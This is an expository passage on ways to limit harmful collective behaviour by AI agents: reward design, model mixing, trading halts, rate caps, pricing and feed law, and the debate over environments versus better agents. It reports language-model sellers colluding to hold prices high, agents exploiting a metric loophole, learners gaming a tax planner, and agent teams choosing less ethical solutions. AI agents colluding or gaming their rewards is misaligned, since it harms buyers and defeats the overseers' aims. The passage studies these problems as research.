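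*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) reports that an AI research system studied the same problem in simulations with ten variables. The standard detector raised false alarms as this kind of one-way amplification grew, and more data made the false alarms worse. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the opposite error is also possible. Warning signs can be absent if an observer measures the wrong part of a system, so their absence does not show that the system is safe.

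None of these tests used groups of AI agents. With programs, researchers don't have to wait for a natural shock. They can create one and time the recovery, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a simulated seller to cut its price. Repeating the test while the programs keep learning would show directly whether recovery is slowing. Fast recovery isn't always good, though. In that market, prices soon returned to their high level, which was bad for buyers.

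## Limiting harmful collective behaviour

People can limit harmful collective behaviour by changing the agents' rewards, the mix and number of agents, the rules under which they interact, or the law that binds their owners. The choice depends largely on who controls the agents. For example, a company that trains every robot in a warehouse can change all their rewards, but a regulator of petrol prices has no such control over any station's pricing program.

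### Rewards learned from group outcomes

In a social dilemma, an agent's reward leaves out the cost to others, so the obvious remedy is to put that cost in. This is hard to do by hand, because designers can often judge a group only at the end of an episode, while a learning agent needs to know which of its many actions were good. Caftory and colleagues propose multi-agent reward prediction, in which a neural network learns to fill the gap. They tested it in Harvest, the game in which a patch stripped of apples stays bare:

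1. Five agents, each with its own policy, play an episode. Each sees only the part of the map around it.
2. A program scores the whole episode on a group measure, such as the total harvest, and stores it.
3. The program draws pairs of stored episodes and notes which one scored higher.
4. A network shared by all the agents learns to give a reward to each combination of a local view and an action, so that the rewards add up to more in the better episode.
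5. Each agent trains with PPO on the rewards that the network predicts for its own actions, and the cycle repeats.

If the predicted rewards add up to *a* in one episode and *b* in the other, the network's probability that the first is better is *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*). Its loss for the pair is

−*w* × ln(probability given to the episode that really scored higher)

where the weight *w* is larger for pairs that are further apart on the group measure. With totals of 2 and 1, the network gives the first episode a probability of 0.73. Before weighting, the loss is 0.31 if the first episode did score higher and 1.31 if it did not. Training reduces the loss by raising the rewards for what agents did in the better episode.

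The joint-episode variant adds up the rewards of all five agents. The local-trajectory variant compares one agent's record from each episode and gives each record the label of its whole episode, so a greedy agent in a restrained group gets credit for the others' restraint.

PPO agents trained with either variant avoided the collapse that occurred under the ordinary apple reward, and neither variant was consistently better over five runs. The joint-episode network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours, although nobody had programmed this. The local-trajectory network showed no significant difference between the two, yet its agents did about as well, so discouraging agents from eating isolated apples can't fully explain how they avoided the collapse.

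Caftory and colleagues suggest another explanation, that stored experience helps the agents recover. Their program keeps up to 5,000 old episodes, including some from before the collapse. Deep Q-learning also stores old experience, and it recovered without a learned reward. Giving PPO agents a similar memory but no learned reward would test this explanation. Rewarding every agent with the group's total harvest would show whether the network is needed.

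The outcome depends heavily on the choice of group measure. When the measure was the total harvest, equality fell steadily under the local-trajectory variant. When it was harvest multiplied by equality, the collapse deepened at first, but agents ended with high equality and no loss of harvest. Some measures also have loopholes. Sustainability in Harvest depends only on when agents collect apples, so agents that each take a single apple at the last step score twice as much as agents that harvest steadily. A designer who noticed this loophole could penalise it by multiplying sustainability by the harvest.

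The designer also has to decide who belongs to the group. If the measure were the joint profit of all sellers in a market, the same method would train them to act as a cartel. Reward prediction therefore shifts much of the problem to choosing the measure. This is still some progress, because people can state and debate an aim for the group more easily than a reward for every action. But the evidence comes from one game with similar agents and exact scores, and the method requires control over how every agent learns.

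### Earlier ways to change rewards

Inequity aversion, which Edward Hughes and others applied to these games in 2018, subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when the agent has more or less than the others. Suppose one agent has 6 apples, another has 2, and the penalty for being ahead is half the gap. The first agent's reward is then 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, and a seventh apple would add only 0.5. This reduces the incentive to take more than others, but agents that take all the apples in equal shares incur no penalty.

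The AI Economist, from Stephan Zheng and others in 2022, trained a planner to set taxes in a simulated economy while workers learned to earn income, without changing the workers' objectives. In more complex versions of the economy, the planner improved the trade-off between equality and output, but the workers also learned to avoid some tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This works when the tax rate falls as income rises. If the rate is 50% on the first 10 coins in a period and 10% on the rest, a worker who earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax, while one who earns nothing and then 20 pays 6.

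In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent steered other learners towards cooperation, and in some games the cooperation lasted after the planner was switched off. It should last where cooperation is an equilibrium even without the planner, as when all drivers keep to the same side of the road. At the fish pond, agents would again be tempted to take more.

### Mixing models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so a common recommendation is to mix models. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends mixing models to counter price collusion, along with steadily adding newcomers and regularly reshuffling which agents interact. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results support reshuffling, since sellers in their study charged much less when they were re-paired. However, reshuffling would also break up useful cooperation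 that depends on agents meeting again.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixing models from different companies. Four sellers, each running on the cheapest model from one of four companies, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Lee repeated each combination of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
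|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Gemini set an opening price of 3.00 in every run, and Claude set 2.50. Both lowered their prices in the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped reacting, even when a rival undercut them. Adding Gemini to a market therefore tended to keep prices high, although prices in the market with all four models were close to the competitive level. The GPT sellers' low profits did not benefit buyers, because these sellers' prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

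On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. None of the individual mixing effects remained significant on Lee's main test after correction for seven comparisons, so the safest conclusion is that a rule requiring different suppliers could raise or lower prices.

Mixing different models does little to limit collective behaviour if the models act alike. Suppose the actions of any two copies of a model have a correlation of 0.5. Splitting 100 agents equally among four unrelated models, instead of running them all on one, reduces the variance of their total action by about 74%. If the actions of agents on different models have a correlation of 0.4, the reduction is only about 15%.

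*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mixed three language models on coding, hiring and peer review tasks, and found that mixing them didn't produce the expected variety. Randomness in each model's output didn't help either, because it produced superficial variation without changing how agents reached consensus. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixed models produced more varied ideas, but some of its comparisons covered only five topics, and more varied ideas may not lead to more varied decisions.

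Diversity is useful when agents need to spread out. In a minority game, agents choose between two options, and those on the less popular side win. Suppose that in a group of 100, some agents run on an advanced model that detects that 60% of the remaining agents choose B. If there are 10 advanced agents, they can all choose A and win. With 20, A becomes too popular unless they make just over a fifth of their choices by private coin toss. With 40, that share rises to just over 70%. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found that language models also needed more private randomness as the share of advanced agents rose.

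Diversity among agents is harmful when they need to do the same thing. For example, language models that were trained on different countries' rules for ambulances blocked the road far more often than models without that training.

### Limiting numbers and adding capacity

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large swarms of agents because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. A limit would make supervision easier, but it would not prevent many of the patterns described so far. The fish pond becomes a dilemma with four agents, and two petrol stations are enough to produce high margins. In markets, fewer sellers can make matters worse. Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers gained more of the extra monopoly profit in pairs than in groups of four.

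Adding capacity works well when demand is fixed. Johnson's seven agents had almost no overloads once there was room for five. But agents may respond to new capacity by using it up, or even in ways that make everyone worse off, as in Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes, each with a narrow road that takes one minute per 100 cars and a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The drivers divide equally, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A city then builds a link that takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads. Everyone takes it, and each trip now lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver returns to either original route because that trip would take 85 minutes.

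### Halts, delays and limits

Trading halts are meant to interrupt a self-reinforcing loop. Prices began to recover after the pause in the flash crash, but a single case can't show that the pause caused the recovery. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again if it falls by 13%. If it falls by 20%, they close for the day. The EU's 2014 financial markets directive requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after large price movements.

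Traders can also anticipate a halt. As prices approach the limit, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to do so before trading stops, and this selling pushes prices closer to the limit. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, and the regulator then suspended it.

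Delaying information can stabilise a group's behaviour or destabilise it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a prediction market could delay publishing total positions so that agents don't herd towards early signals. On a road, a delay could instead make traffic swing more widely. Suppose drivers overreact, so that each day traffic falls by 1.5 times the excess they see. With current figures, an excess of 10 cars becomes −5 (five cars too few), then 2.5, and continues to shrink towards zero. With figures a day old, the excess goes 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, about 36, and the swings keep growing.

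Slowing every seller's price changes by the same amount would probably do little to reduce collusion. A seller that undercuts its rival keeps the extra customers for longer, but the price war that follows also lasts longer. To work, the delay would have to be long enough that sellers care much less about profits after the war.

Rate limits and usage caps reduce flooding. Lee and colleagues suggest similar caps when agents for well-resourced users take most of the appointments or other scarce places. Owners can get around a cap on each agent by running more agents, as the many registered agents per person on Moltbook suggest. A limit on each owner would be harder to evade, but the platform would need to know who owns each agent.

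### Hidden counts, broken ties and new rankings

Hiding popularity counts removes one source of self-reinforcement. The Music Lab experiment provides the best evidence for this approach, but hiding counts changed little on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform. It also takes away a rough guide to quality, and it doesn't stop a ranking program from using the counts.

Agents can also protect themselves if the rules let them choose their partners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that Fu and others found cooperation among language-model agents rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when they could cut ties with those that didn't cooperate. An excluded agent could get around this by returning under a new name. If the group responds by distrusting all newcomers, honest ones suffer too.

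Of the interventions, changes to ranking have been studied most in people, including through the Bluesky feeds. They can reliably reduce hostile content, but their measured effects on attitudes are small or absent, and no experiment has shown how creators would adapt. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a warning, because publishers found afterwards that divisive posts did well.

### The law on pricing software

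The law on pricing still centres on agreements between firms. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is still liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm set the price. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is a contract, combination or conspiracy. Neither law clearly covers two programs that learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices, without contact between their owners.

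Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 325 has made it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price. The term covers methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data, so it would probably not cover two petrol stations using separate programs.

In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a narrower approach in a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The settlement would let the company train its models on landlords' non-public data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

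Most evidence about enforcement comes from simulated markets. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which language models divided markets between them. Outside enforcement reduced the collusion, but a ban in the models' instructions did not. In another experiment, a simple instruction against collusion brought prices close to cost, so the effect of an instruction seems to depend on the setting. In Lee's own results, Gemini did the most of the three colluding models to keep prices high but earned the least from it in mixed markets, so holding the price leader liable would miss the models that gained more.

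### The law on ranked feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates ranking more directly. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate (Articles 34 and 35). Article 38 requires these larger platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling.

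None of this bans engagement-based ranking. A feed can rank posts by their total likes from all users without profiling anyone, but this still ranks by popularity, as the Music Lab's sorted column did. An opt-out also helps only people who use it and can keep it on. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching users back after they had chosen a feed without profiling. Even for people who opt out, the effects may be modest, because neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found that turning an algorithm off significantly changed political attitudes.

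The closest American equivalents are state laws about children. California's Senate Bill 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent, and New York passed a similar law in 2024. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the California law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

### The case for the shared environment

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety efforts should focus as much on the environment that agents share as on each agent. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If nothing else changes, fewer boats will turn back next time. Norms, reputation and law give some protection to people who show restraint, but AI agents have little such protection so far. Bariach and Law still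 consider it essential to train safe agents, but they argue that well-behaved agents will always meet others that are not, and may lose to them.

Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* adds that nobody can impose good training on every AI company. Even agents with good training can behave worse together. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that teams of agents in a simulated consultancy and a software team found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. Großmann (2026) cites this among several studies of groups in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, but notes that none showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Better training might therefore have prevented some of the harm.

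### The case for better agents

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules alone can't always prevent harmful collective behaviour, because a rule can depend only on what its maker can observe. Suppose each agent at a pond can safely take three fish in a good year but only one in a bad year, and the agents know which kind of year it is but the rule maker doesn't. A limit of one wastes fish in good years, while a limit of three lets selfish agents overfish in bad ones. Agents that care about the group could take the safe number each year without a rule.

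Huang and colleagues model such agents as maximising their own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff, where the number λ represents their concern for others. In the earlier fish-pond example, taking an extra unit gives an agent 2 but lowers the total payoff of the group of ten by 7. The agent therefore holds back if 2 − 7λ is negative, which requires λ to be above about 0.29. A designer can calculate this threshold in advance.

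They prove that when rules are too coarse in this way, self-interested agents fall short of the best outcome on average, whatever the rule. Much of this result is already contained in the premise that in some situations no efficient outcome is an equilibrium under any available rule. The premise fails if rules can distinguish every relevant case or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. The proof doesn't show how often real rules are that limited. In their simulations, prosocial language-model agents did better than selfish ones with every type of contract they tested.

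Prosocial agents are easy to exploit. At the pond, a single selfish agent gains at the expense of the other nine. Owners who choose agents for their results would then prefer the selfish one, as with the fishing boats. Huang and colleagues therefore call for ways to certify that an agent is cooperative. This certification would be part of the environment. They also cite a proof that altruism can do harm in some congestion games, where the best action depends on what others do.

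The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently chose the selfish action in one-shot dilemmas. It adds that prosocial training can help, but only where providers and users choose to deploy it.

### Who would govern the environment

Someone has to enforce and update the environment's rules. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that incentives weaken as participants adapt. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents but fails when many flood the channel to get ahead of one another.

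Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers several institutions with different powers, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to correct the harm. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes holding identifiable people or organisations accountable and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. These records would also make it harder to evade limits by running more agents or returning under a new name.

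Agents might write some rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of five agents share a simulated fishery-style commons and pass laws that the simulation enforces. The study covers only one kind of resource and five random seeds per main condition.

Großmann's objection applies to both sides. A group of individually safe agents can still be unsafe, and even if the group is safe, its effects on the people and institutions around it remain an open question. In practice, the better starting point depends on who has both the power and a reason to act. Petrol companies have little reason to buy software that takes drivers' costs into account, so lower prices there depend mainly on competition and its enforcement. Where agents from many countries interact on an open website with no effective authority, their training may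 be the only safeguard.
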